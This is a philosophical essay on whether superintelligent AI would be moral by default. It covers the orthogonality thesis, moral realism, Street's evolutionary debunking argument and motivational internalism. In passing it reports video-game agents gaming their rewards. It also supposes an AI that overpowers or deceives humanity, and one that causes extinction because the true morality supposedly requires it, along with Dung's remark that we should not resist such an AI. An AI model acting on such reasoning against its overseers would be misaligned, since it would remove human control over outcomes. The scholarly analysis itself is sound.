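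If ethical understanding is part of what "capable" means, the access premise becomes true by definition, given that there are moral truths to understand. But then skill at physics or chess is not enough to show that an agent is capable. Agents that lack this kind of capability may also be worth worrying about. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, observes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence. He also thinks Müller and Cannon's objection fails, because a superintelligence might give the best available answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about any of it. In that case, the access premise would be true and the motivation premise false.

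Peter Railton has defended a more cautious link, as Dung describes it. Railton suggests that learning to respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, partly on the grounds that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If he is right, highly intelligent systems might be moral by default. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Railton does not claim that an intelligent system without morality is impossible. It would still matter a great deal for judging how worried to be about such systems.

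Dung sees some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by rewarding them. A system can become very good at collecting more or less any reward its engineers choose. Some systems trained to play video games learned to score highly by skilfully going round in circles forever, which shows that considerable ability can go with a pointless objective. But winning a game requires far less understanding than coping with the whole world, and Dung leaves open whether training with any reward at all could produce the ability to cope with the world.

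### Häggström's and Dung's versions

Häggström and Dung have both written out versions of the argument, and both doubt that it works. Häggström calls the combination of assumptions it needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There are three of them, which he takes from his earlier paper *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019):

- moral realism, that there is an objectively true morality;
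- moral cognitivism of a kind that allows any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn what that morality is;
- moral internalism of a kind that compels any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows the true morality to act in accordance with it.

Häggström uses "moral cognitivism" to mean that moral truths are knowable. Most philosophers use the term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which someone can hold while also thinking that nobody will ever find out which of those beliefs are true. Häggström's internalism is also much stronger than the usual kind, which holds that a moral judgement motivates to some degree. His version holds that a moral judgement *compels* action, so it combines the motivation premise with the strength premise.

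The Tall Order therefore comes close to covering four of the five premises. It falls short on access, because an agent able to learn the true morality may never do so. It leaves out the fifth premise, content, which Häggström addresses separately with the example of hedonium. He says that whether the Tall Order would save us depends on what the true morality implies about human extinction.

He doubts that the Tall Order holds, and remarks on how benign the universe would be if it did, since the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strove to move the world away from what is objectively bad. But he does not claim to have refuted it. He argues that a paperclip-maker would not drop its goal merely because another was worthier, but admits that this assumes stable goals of this kind are possible, which the Tall Order would put in doubt. He also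 credits Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, with observing that there are positions in between. The orthogonality thesis implies that an agent that revises its goals over time could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it could settle on only one. Between these, agents might be able to settle on a limited number of goals, some of them kind and some not.

In Dung's version of the argument, there are objective moral truths and they are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them. Given motivational internalism, it would then necessarily be motivated to act morally. Dung rejects this argument because he thinks it misunderstands what internalism implies about an agent that makes moral claims but acts very immorally.

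Dung's version has gaps in the same places. It again moves from the claim that moral truths can be known to the claim that a superintelligence would know them. On the strength of moral motivation, Dung notes that many internalists think other motives can defeat a moral one, and that many accept internalism only for agents who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. The argument fails on these weaker views, so he grants a stronger one to give it the best chance. But even the strong internalism he defines requires only that the agent is motivated, and doesn't specify how strongly. On the content of morality, he concedes that a moral superintelligence might cause our extinction if that were morally good, and adds that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

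People often shorten the argument to moral realism and motivational internalism, its two best-known ingredients. Realism supplies the existence premise, if the moral truths bind everyone, and internalism supplies the motivation premise. The premises about access, strength and content are still missing. Even if realism and internalism are both true, the brilliant reasoner that never forms a moral belief is still possible, since internalism applies only to agents that make moral judgements. The agent whose moral motive is always outweighed is also possible, because a motive can be real and weak. The agent that refrains from interfering and lets the villagers drink may know the whole moral truth and follow it, because neither realism nor internalism specifies what that truth requires.

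### How many philosophers accept both

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers which views they accept or lean towards. Among metaethicists, according to Dung, 65.35% favoured moral realism and 25.88% anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. The rest gave other answers, and some respondents chose more than one. According to the survey's page on moral motivation, internalism was slightly ahead among philosophers of all kinds, with 41.01% against 39.33%, and nearly 12% were undecided.

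Multiplying the two figures for metaethicists, 0.6535 and 0.4118, gives the share who accept both realism and internalism, about 0.27, only if realists are just as likely as other metaethicists to be internalists. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, although he gives no figure. If he is right, the share is below 0.27. The trilemma that Smith called the moral problem helps to explain why realists would tend towards externalism. A philosopher who accepts the Humean theory of motivation and finds internalism compelling has reason to conclude that moral judgements are not beliefs, which leads away from realism. If she accepts the Humean theory and wants to remain a realist, the obvious thing to give up is internalism.

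Suppose, as an invented example, that 65 of 100 metaethicists are realists and 41 are internalists. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 people would hold both. But if 20 of the realists and 21 of the other 35 people were internalists, the totals would be the same and only 20 people would hold both. The survey's two percentages alone are compatible with an overlap among metaethicists of anywhere from about 7% to 41%, assuming that the same people answered both questions.

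Even the correct overlap would not show how many metaethicists accept the argument, because some of the internalists may hold only one of the weaker views that Dung mentions. He also notes that the survey had no question about moral scepticism, so it does not measure how many respondents think moral truths are knowable. And the share of philosophers who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true.

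To calculate that probability, we start with the probability that there are moral truths binding on every agent. We then need the probability that a capable truth-seeker would find them *if* they exist, and the probability of each later premise assuming the earlier ones are true. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, we can multiply them. Someone who gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.8 should give all of them together 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, while 0.9 for each gives about 0.59. Häggström is unsure how well ordinary probability suits a metaethical claim, but he thinks the Tall Order deserves a probability somewhere between zero and one. He thinks the chance that it holds is a reason to worry less about a superintelligent AI, but not to stop worrying.

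## Moral realism: whether there is a moral truth, whether a truth-seeker would find it, and what it says

The probability of the existence premise depends on what sort of thing a moral truth would be, and people who agree about the chemistry of a well can disagree completely about this. We can compare their views by imagining an agent that believes every truth and no falsehood, and asking what it would believe about warning the villagers. If the agent has no moral belief about warning them, that can't be because it overlooked a moral truth.

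### What a perfectly accurate agent would believe

The most ambitious view is non-naturalist realism. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) describes it as the view that evaluative facts do not reduce to natural facts and play no part in causal explanations. Derek Parfit held a view of this kind. If he was right, the agent knows that the villagers' danger is a reason to warn them, and that it would still be a reason if nobody cared about them. No amount of chemistry or medicine could have taught the agent this. The existence premise requires truths that bind every agent whatever it wants, and non-naturalism supplies them.

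Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton takes a person's good to be what a fully informed version of her would want her to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Railton then takes moral rightness to be, roughly, what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally. On this view, an accurate agent would believe that a warning serves those interests and that its rightness consists in serving them. But Railton is a Humean about motivation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and he denies that moral requirements give every rational agent a reason to comply. An agent with no interest in the villagers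 could know all of Railton's moral truths and ignore them without being irrational.

Richard Boyd's "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988) compares goodness to health. People need friendship, love, cooperation, some control over their lives, art and exercise, and these goods tend to support one another. Boyd identifies goodness with the whole cluster, and thinks our word "good" refers to it because the cluster has regulated how we use the word. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1991 with an imaginary planet much like Earth, where a different property regulates the use of "good". On Boyd's theory the two peoples are talking about different things, although they seem to disagree about what to do. A truth-seeker could describe both properties perfectly and still have to decide which to follow. This matters because conclusions about what is good, unlike scientific conclusions, "ideally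 issue in action", as Clarke-Doane puts it in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026).

Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to some set of standards. Gilbert Harman's "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) says that claims about what someone ought to do depend on agreements that person shares. Harman imagines beings from outer space with no concern for human life, and thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to harm us. If the accurate agent were such a being, it would know that the villagers' standards call for a warning without caring about those standards.

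Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie, think that ordinary moral claims describe something that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral talk, on this view, to medieval talk about unicorns. If they are right, the accurate agent would not believe that anyone morally ought to warn the villagers, or that silence was morally permissible, since both are moral claims.

Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements are not beliefs, so the agent could have every true belief and still make no moral judgements. Some non-cognitivists still speak of moral truth. Häggström quotes a podcast in which Simon Blackburn complained that the realism of Parfit and Thomas Scanlon often amounts to little more than "thumping the table", and said he was just as certain as they were that stomping on babies is wrong. But when Blackburn calls it true that someone should warn the villagers,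 he is expressing an attitude, so an agent without that attitude has not overlooked a fact in the way it might overlook arsenic.

### The Good that moves whoever grasps it

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie reads Plato as holding that knowledge of the Good overrides every other motive. If Plato was right, knowing the Good would be enough to motivate an agent, whatever its existing motives. Even an agent that had never cared about anyone could come to know the Good and be devoted to it from then on. Whether this would help the villagers would still depend on what is good.

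The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies this as a strong form of existence internalism. Existence internalism in general holds that nothing can have a normative status, such as being good, unless it can motivate. Motivational internalism, as defined earlier, is about people's judgements, including false ones. If someone wrongly judges that she ought to poison the well, motivational internalism implies that she is motivated to do it, even though the poisoning has no goodness that could motivate her.

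Bernard Williams also connected reasons with motivation, but he thought that a person has a reason to do something only if her existing motives could lead her to do it. Plato's Good would motivate the indifferent agent at the well, whereas Williams would conclude that the agent had no reason to warn anyone.

Mackie thought that objective values would have to be as Plato described them, and concluded that there are none. His argument from queerness is that a property with "to-be-pursuedness" built into it would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it. By contrast, a chemist who finds arsenic in a well learns something about the water, but whether she wants to do anything about it depends on her.

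Christine Korsgaard replied that the world is full of things that tell us what to do and make us do it, namely people and other animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers find this idea elusive. A crying baby certainly seems to make demands, but not everyone who hears it responds.

The more usual reply is that realists don't need the property Mackie described. People who are weak-willed or depressed sometimes know what they ought to do without being moved to do it, and a plausible account of moral properties has to allow for this. The reply works, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to argue from knowledge to care. It makes moral properties easier to believe in by giving up their power to motivate, which was the reason knowing the moral truth would be enough to make someone care.

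The queerness objection also has a more modest form. Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), finds it queer that a fact could count in favour of an act whatever the agent wants. The existence premise needs such facts, even if they motivate nobody. Many realists answer that we already accept something similar about belief. For example, a laboratory report is a reason to think that a well is contaminated, even for a landowner who would rather not think so.

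### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If there are moral truths, a truth-seeker still has to find them. Street argues that realists cannot explain, except by luck, how human beings could have found them. She begins with natural selection. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to seek out the danger would have died, and one that took kinship as a reason to attack would have killed its young. People almost everywhere believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay people who help them. Hardly anyone holds the opposite beliefs, though those beliefs are logically consistent.

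Street thinks that selection worked on tendencies older and simpler than full-blown moral judgements, which we do not inherit. These are tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and she thinks we share them with chimpanzees. They later influenced what people believed when they began to reflect. If we had evolved like lions, men might feel that killing another man's infants was called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that the biology is partly speculative, and argues only that realists face a dilemma if the evolutionary facts are roughly like this.

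Moral realists can say that the selective pressures on our moral beliefs had no relation to the moral truth. Those pressures might still have led us to true beliefs, but we shouldn't expect them to have done so. Street thinks that when we reflect, we can only test some of our evaluative judgements against others. If most of the judgements we started with are off the mark, we would mostly be using mistaken judgements to correct other mistaken ones.

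Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that, as a scientific hypothesis, it is worse than her adaptive link account. According to the adaptive link account, the judgement that one should help those who help one is useful in the same way as the reflex to pull a hand away from a hot surface. Both connect a situation with a response that helps the creature to have descendants. This explanation works whether the judgement is true or false. Beliefs about predators are different, because someone who believes that there is a lion in the grass benefits from running only if there is one.

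Realists have defended both horns of Street's dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one horn if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false. Others say that Street's argument proves too much, because natural selection also shaped our sense of what counts as evidence. A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), gives the common form of this reply, in which anti-realism about reasons for belief is "crazy talk". Street was willing to accept anti-realism about those reasons too.

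*Knowing What Matters* (Chappell 2012) gives the most direct realist answer, which is that evolution is irrelevant. If moral facts cause nothing, then our moral beliefs have non-moral causes, whether those are evolution, culture or anything else. Parfit had tried to show that evolution does not explain our moral beliefs, which *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) says left his view "hostage to empirical fortune". Chappell prefers to deny that having non-moral causes is enough to discredit a belief.

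He says we would judge whether an alien species was morally reliable by looking at how it lived. If the aliens were sympathetic and helped one another, we would think they were roughly reliable, and if they tortured for fun, we would not. We can assess ourselves in the same way. This uses our moral beliefs to check those same beliefs, but Parfit had pointed out that nobody can show that a clock is right without assuming something about the time.

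Street replied that this is like insisting, for no good reason, that one has won the New York Lottery. She argued that there are a great many coherent moralities, at most one of them is true, and the realist just assumes that it is her own. Chappell answered that the tickets in a fair lottery have equal chances because a physical mechanism picks the winner at random, but nothing picked the moral truth that way. He sees no reason to think that "pain is good" is as probable as "pain is bad". He suggests that someone whose psychology fits the moral facts can know them, even if she can't prove to a sceptic that it fits.

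### The coherent Caligula

Chappell's answer may well protect human moral knowledge, but the access premise covers every sufficiently capable truth-seeker, including those that start from very different values. Street has imagined some of them, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One is a man who lives to count blades of grass. The best-known, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He knows exactly what his victims feel, he has thought through every argument against torture, and none of his values conflict. If reasoning only brings an agent's judgements into line with one another and with the facts, further reasoning would not lead him to stop torturing.

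Street, a constructivist, thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values, and concludes that what matters depends on where the agent starts. Chappell concludes that Caligula is simply wrong. Their disagreement makes little difference to the access premise, since neither thinks that coherent reasoning would have to change Caligula's mind. A realist can say that he has missed the truth, but must then accept that an agent can reason flawlessly and still miss it.

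Under Bayes's rule, an agent's new odds on a hypothesis are its old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When the laboratory test raised the two agents' credence in contamination from 0.05 to 0.9, their odds rose from 1:19 to 9:1. The result must therefore have been 171 times likelier if the well was contaminated than if it was not.

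Suppose that a kind agent has a credence of 0.99 that suffering is bad, and that Caligula has a credence of 0.01. If the badness of suffering has no effects, it does not make any observation more likely, so the factor is 1, and after a lifetime of observation the two still have credences of 0.99 and 0.01. An observation could change their minds if they already accepted some connection between morality and what they observe, such as that most people's consciences are reliable, but Caligula has no reason to accept such a connection. The calculation leaves out insight gained by pure thought, which is how many non-naturalists think we learn moral truths.

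### The case for access

Michael Huemer defends that kind of insight in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He starts from the principle that we may reasonably assume things are as they appear unless we have grounds for doubt. Some things appear true to the senses and others to the intellect, and Huemer calls the intellectual appearances intuitions. For example, it appears on reflection that enjoyment is better than suffering, and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime she did not commit. On his view, these intuitions come from the same reason we use to see that if stick A is longer than stick B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. They do not require the strange extra faculty that Mackie ridiculed. If Huemer is right, a being that reasons much better than we do should also have better moral intuitions.

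In a 2016 paper, Huemer added an argument from history. Over several centuries, people in many societies have turned against slavery, judicial torture and the subjection of women. He thinks the best explanation is that they have gradually been discovering moral truths. But growing wealth, trade and literacy might explain much of this change. Everyone involved was also human and had some sympathy to appeal to, so the history does not show that the coherent Caligula would have turned against slavery.

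Some people argue that artificial minds far more intelligent than ours could also find moral truth. In "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?" (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the familiar story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. To deceive us, the AI would presumably have to understand moral philosophy better than any human, yet it would never use that understanding to question its goal. Aaronson accepts that such an AI is possible but denies that this is obvious.

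The fuller argument starts from the claim that people can see that pleasure is worth pursuing for its own sake and paperclips are not, even though natural selection equipped them only to leave descendants. They can also see that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which have no effect on anyone's senses. On this view, general intelligence can therefore discover truths that are remote from survival and cause nothing. It would be very strange if a mind could master all of mathematics but miss something about pain that is obvious to a child.

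The comparison with mathematics is a good answer to anyone who thinks causeless truths are unknowable, but mathematics has a check that ethics seems to lack. Euclid's proof shows that anyone who accepts ordinary arithmetic but denies that there are infinitely many primes contradicts himself. Nobody has found a contradiction in the coherent Caligula. A mind that is superb at detecting inconsistency might therefore correct all its mathematical errors without correcting any of its moral ones. Defenders of the argument reply that reasoning also lets us see new truths directly. They may be right, but very able philosophers have reflected on ethics all their lives and reported seeing incompatible things. The defenders have to assume that far greater intelligence would end these disagreements, although the intelligence we know of has not.

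Defenders also appeal to an example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit specified that the man has no false beliefs. He knows how bad the pain will be, that he is the one who will suffer it, and that the calendar is a convention. Parfit still thought him irrational. Defenders argue that a very intelligent agent would see that the day of the week is irrelevant, and would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. But the example suggests that someone can get all the ordinary facts right and still want something absurd, which is awkward for anyone who expects better knowledge of the facts to cure him.

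Street defended this man too, in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of her readings of the case, on which his preferences change at midnight. He then spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged on Monday, so his earlier and later selves are in effect working against each other. That is a practical problem, which a cleverer version of him might try to solve. On her other reading, he does not mind the pain even when Tuesday comes, and it is much harder to say what he is doing wrong.

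Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, leaves moral realism aside and asks what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to believe. They must believe that there is some goal no highly efficient agent in the real world could have. They must then also believe that a society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build an agent with that goal would fail, that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one, and that a whole society that badly wanted to achieve the goal could not do so. Armstrong rightly finds these claims extraordinarily strong. They are less of a problem for the access premise by itself, since a society could know that its goal was wicked and still pursue it efficiently. Someone who thinks only that very intelligent agents would *usually* discover the moral truth need not accept any of them.

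### Whether a reasoner has to feel

Even if a child can see that pain is bad, a truth-seeker might not, because the child has felt pain and the truth-seeker may not have. Frank Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) describes Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves it and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Similarly, a truth-seeker that had never felt anything might be able to trace every nerve signal and predict how people in pain will behave without knowing what is bad about pain.

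Someone can know that an experience is bad without having had it. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows that having one is terrible, because she has had other pains and can imagine something worse. An agent without any feelings would have to rely on testimony. It could easily learn that people call pain "bad" and go to great lengths to avoid it, but to conclude that pain really *is* bad, it would have to trust their judgment. Since people also evolved to enjoy sugar and revenge, the agent might reasonably question why it should trust them about this.

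Boyd suggests that sympathy has a role in moral knowledge too. He thinks that normal people learn how well others are doing, and what would help or hurt them, partly by imagining themselves in the others' place. Someone who couldn't do this would tend to get moral facts wrong. An agent with enough data might avoid this problem by using a good enough theory of human beings to predict their distress without sharing it. That might be enough for moral knowledge on Boyd's view, since he takes moral facts to be natural facts about human needs.

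Chappell draws a closer connection with feeling and desire. In his sketch, the psychology that fits the moral facts includes desires as well as habits of inference, so if an outcome is desirable in itself, an agent with that psychology desires it for itself. If the relief of suffering is such an outcome, this agent already wants others not to suffer. It may learn much more about morality by reasoning, but it had some of its moral care before it began. The original argument was supposed to show how an agent *without* such care could reason its way to it.

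### What the true morality might require

Even an agent that found the moral truth and followed it might not care about anyone else. According to ethical egoism, each agent ought to do what is best for itself. If egoism were true, a perfectly moral agent would warn the villagers only when it stood to gain. Few philosophers are egoists, but egoism is surprisingly hard to refute. Realising that pleasure is worth pursuing does not refute it, because an egoist realises this too and pursues her own pleasure.

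The usual next step is to argue that the difference between oneself and others is arbitrary, so if my pain is bad, yours is just as bad. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick found it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view of the Universe". But he also thought it undeniable that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental, and he could not prove that an egoist was wrong to give it weight. He was left with two principles, egoism and impartial benevolence, that both seemed rational but could conflict, and he never found a way to choose between them.

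Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to settle the matter in 2012 with an argument like Street's. They said natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone would think a stranger's good equally important. They concluded that evolution undermines our confidence in egoism but not in impartial benevolence. Guy Kahane objected in 2014 that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains our selfishness. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, an impartial agent may be left with equal concern for everyone but no justified beliefs about what is good for them.

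Impartial benevolence has its own dangers. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the case for turning us into what Bostrom calls hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, could be overwhelming. If each of 8 billion people enjoys 1 unit of pleasure a year on balance, and the matter and energy that sustain one person could produce 1,000 units in a more efficient form, then replacing everyone would raise the total from 8 billion units a year to 8 trillion. The numbers are invented, but the human brain evolved to help its owner survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also the best possible device for producing pleasure.

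A morality concerned only with suffering might be worse for us, even if a compassionate ruler followed it. In 1958 R. N. Smart pointed out that if our only duty were to minimise suffering, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly ought to use it.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who think a superintelligence would reason its way to ethics, accept that the true morality might call for human extinction. They say this would undermine the point of calling extinction a risk. Häggström only partly agrees. He says that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true but an AI would not automatically discover and obey it, its designers could give it other values. They would then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

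Most of us are confident that the true morality would not require anyone to turn us into hedonium. Huemer's principle, that we may trust how things seem until we find a reason not to, gives this confidence some support, since it certainly seems wrong to kill everyone for the sake of a more efficient source of pleasure. But natural selection would have given us the belief that humanity should survive whether or not it was true. And the argument from superior reasoning assumes that a far better mind would see moral truths that we have missed. Many slave owners in 1750 were confident that morality permitted slavery, a belief that was comfortable for them and that a wiser being would not have confirmed.

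## Motivational internalism and the amoralist

Suppose an agent has discovered the moral truth about the well and now believes that it ought to warn the villagers. Whether it wants to warn them depends on the motivation premise, and the usual reason for accepting that premise is motivational internalism. *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson 2017) introduces the view with an example from Michael Smith. Two friends are expecting a charity collector, and one persuades the other that he ought to give. When the collector knocks, we expect the persuaded friend to give. If he doesn't, we look for an explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. If he had only come to believe that he *could* help the charity by giving, we wouldn't be puzzled if he didn't give.

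Externalists agree that people usually want to do what they think they ought to do, but they attribute this to human nature or upbringing, which another kind of agent might not share. Internalists attribute it to what a moral judgement is. If internalists are right, the connection between judgement and motivation holds for every agent that makes moral judgements, human or not.

### From simple to communal internalism

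Internalists have defended several versions of their view, which Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, classify roughly as follows.

| Version | Claim | When an agent can judge that it ought to warn the villagers and have no wish to |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. | Never |
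| Conditional | The same, provided that she is psychologically normal (or practically rational, or morally perceptive). | When it fails the condition |
| Deferred | Necessarily, anyone who makes such a judgement either has some motivation to act on it or has made connected moral judgements that came with motivation. | When connected judgements of its own have moved it |
| Communal | As in the deferred version, but the connected judgements can be those of other people in her community. | When moral judgements generally move the people around it |

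Simple internalism is the motivation premise. Many internalists have given it up because people who are depressed or exhausted seem to make sincere moral judgements without wanting to act on them. A depressed man may be sure that he ought to ring his sister in hospital and have no inclination to do so. One could reply that he still has a disposition to ring her, which the depression masks, much as a padded box masks the fragility of a vase. But Faraci and McPherson observe that simple internalism would then be false, since he would have the disposition without being motivated.

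Conditional internalists accept such cases and add a condition that the depressed man fails to meet. If the condition is psychological normality, a "normal" mind is one in which judgement and motivation work together as they should, not merely a common kind of mind. This is clear enough for a human being who has fallen ill. But suppose that a very different kind of agent makes moral judgements that have never influenced what it wants. It is hard to say what would be normal for this agent, since nothing in it has broken down. This version of internalism is false if the agent counts as normal, and otherwise gives us no reason to expect a warning.

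Smith and Christine Korsgaard prefer practical rationality as the condition, so that someone unmoved by her own moral judgement is irrational. "Rational" can't mean "moved by one's moral judgements" here, or the claim would be trivial, so Faraci and McPherson take it to mean that a person's attitudes cohere with one another. A very capable agent might well be coherent in this sense, and this version of internalism would then imply that its moral judgements motivate it. But philosophers disagree about whether coherence requires being moved by one's moral judgements.

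According to John McDowell and others, a person who properly sees what a situation morally requires is moved by seeing it. This view would also connect judgement to motivation in a morally perceptive agent. But an agent might believe that it ought to warn the villagers only because a reliable adviser told it so. The view would not imply that this agent is motivated to warn them, because the agent has not seen the requirement for itself.

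According to deferred internalism, an agent's first moral judgement must come with some motivation, but later ones need not. This version suits cases in which someone loses her motivation without changing her mind. A woman who used to devote herself to other people, and no longer cares about anyone, may still think that a life of service is good. Milton's Satan, whom Simon Blackburn discusses, is another example. If the woman had *never* cared about anyone, we might doubt that she really thought so. On this view, an agent that once cared about its duty could stand at the well, judge that it ought to warn the villagers, and feel nothing.

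The communal version of internalism rests on cases like Anethicalia, an imaginary planet in Faraci and McPherson. Its inhabitants speak a language almost exactly like English and often claim that they "ought" to save the dying and care for their children, but these claims never motivate them. Communal internalists doubt that the Anethicalians mean what we mean by "ought". Critics answer that the case is too strange to support much of a conclusion. People presumably have moral words because they care about things like cooperation and want to keep track of them, so it is puzzling why a society that cared about none of this would have such words.

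The communal version helps the villagers least of the four. On this version, an indifferent agent's moral judgements can be genuine because the people who taught the agent the word "ought" are motivated by their own moral judgements.

### How little motivation is enough

All four versions require only *some* motivation, so none of them supports the strength premise, that the moral motive prevails. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, defends simple internalism on the ground that the motivation it requires can be weak. Critics usually describe someone who fails to do what she thinks right and reports no wish to do it. Eggers argues that such cases don't show that moral motivation was absent, because what a person does shows only which of her motives was strongest, and people are poor judges of motives too weak to affect what they do.

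Eggers proposes a better test, adapted from Hume. A man who thinks lying is wrong must choose between two possible worlds, one where people are honest with each other and one where they often lie. He won't live in either, nobody will know what he chose, he feels no benevolence, and he has no general desire to do what is right. Eggers thinks the man would still choose the honest world, because it seems morally better to him and he has no motive to choose the other. An externalist has to say that the man would have no preference. It is hard to know how much to trust our reaction to this case. Nearly everyone we have met who disapproved of lying also disliked it, so we may be imagining that the man has a dislike the description was meant to exclude.

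Even if Eggers is right, his test is like the well example, except that the agent loses nothing by warning the villagers instead of losing 1. Any value it places on doing its duty is then enough to make it warn them, and simple internalism guarantees only that it places some value on doing its duty. An agent that values doing its duty at 0.01 satisfies simple internalism, but would let the villagers drink if warning them meant losing 0.02. Internalism is easier to defend when it claims less motivation, but it then gives less assurance that an agent will warn the villagers.

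Faraci and McPherson mention a stronger claim from Allan Gibbard, that anyone who judges that she ought to do something, and is of one mind about it, will try to do it. This would supply the strength premise for agents of one mind, but it seems to rule out weakness of will. Another stronger claim is that a person's moral motivation is proportionate to her degree of moral belief. Nick Zangwill has argued against it with cases in which a person's motivation weakens though she believes as firmly as before. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't help much, since a motive could be proportionate to a belief and still be tiny when the agent was certain.

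### Planets and moral judgements

Even if judgement and motivation always go together, the judgement might not produce the motivation. *Constitutional* internalists hold that it does, because of the kind of state a moral judgement is. It might be a kind of desire, for example, or a belief that produces one. Jon Tresan has defended a *non-constitutional* internalism, which he explains with an analogy, retold by Björklund and colleagues. Necessarily, a planet orbits a star, but only because we don't call a body a planet unless it does, not because planets have a special nature that forces them into orbit. (This is the strict sense of "planet", which excludes what astronomers call "rogue planets".) Calling Mars a planet doesn't keep it in orbit, and if a passing star flung it out of the solar system, it would stop being a planet in this sense.

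Similarly, perhaps we don't call a belief a moral judgement unless suitable motivation accompanies it. The belief itself could be inert, with the motivation coming from elsewhere. Faraci and McPherson compare this to a "Tuesday belief", meaning any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday. People necessarily have Tuesday beliefs only on Tuesdays, but this follows from the definition and needs no psychological explanation.

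Elizabeth Radcliffe finds a related view in Hume, on which a belief about morality counts as a moral judgement only if it was caused by a feeling, such as disapproval, which also provides the motivation. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, objects that people can reach genuine moral beliefs without such a feeling, by reasoning from other moral beliefs or by trusting someone else's word.

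Suppose two agents at the well both believe, in exactly the same sense, that a warning is required. One of them is fond of the villagers and wants to warn them, and the other is indifferent. On Tresan's kind of view, applied to individuals, only the fond agent makes a moral judgement. But the indifferent agent isn't missing any belief, and there is nothing further for it to discover. Its belief would come to deserve the name "moral judgement" if it began to care about the villagers, just as Mars would become a planet again if something put it back into orbit. (Tresan's own version is communal, so it could count both as moral judgements.)

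Tresan argues that the intuitions people cite for internalism support only this weaker kind. If someone calls helping "right" but is never moved to help, we may be reluctant to say that she has a moral opinion. Our concept of a moral opinion is enough to explain this reluctance, whether or not moral opinions move anybody. This weaker internalism could then be a necessary truth even if no moral judgement had ever moved anyone, so an argument from moral knowledge to moral care needs the constitutional kind.

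### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Smith argues for a closer connection between moral judgment and motivation, based on what happens when people change their moral views. Kauppinen points out that this argument contains two challenges to externalists, which philosophers often treat as one.

One challenge for externalists is to explain why motives follow moral judgements so reliably. Smith describes a friend from graduate school who believed that it was always right to maximise happiness. After years of argument, the friend came to think that it was sometimes right to do more for his family and friends, even when the total happiness produced could not justify this, and his motives changed accordingly. An internalist can say that the new judgement gave him a new desire to benefit his family and friends for its own sake. According to Smith, an externalist has to say that he had always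 wanted to do whatever was right, and that he first promoted happiness and later favoured his family and friends as a means to that end. Smith thinks that only someone defending a theory would describe the man this way.

The other challenge is Smith's charge that this sort of motive is a fetish. It concerns what kind of motive a moral judgement would bring. If Smith is right, a truth-seeker that came to judge that it ought to help the villagers would directly want to help them, as Ann wanted her sick neighbour to eat. On the view he attacks, it would at best be like Ben, who brought the neighbour food because that was the right thing to do.

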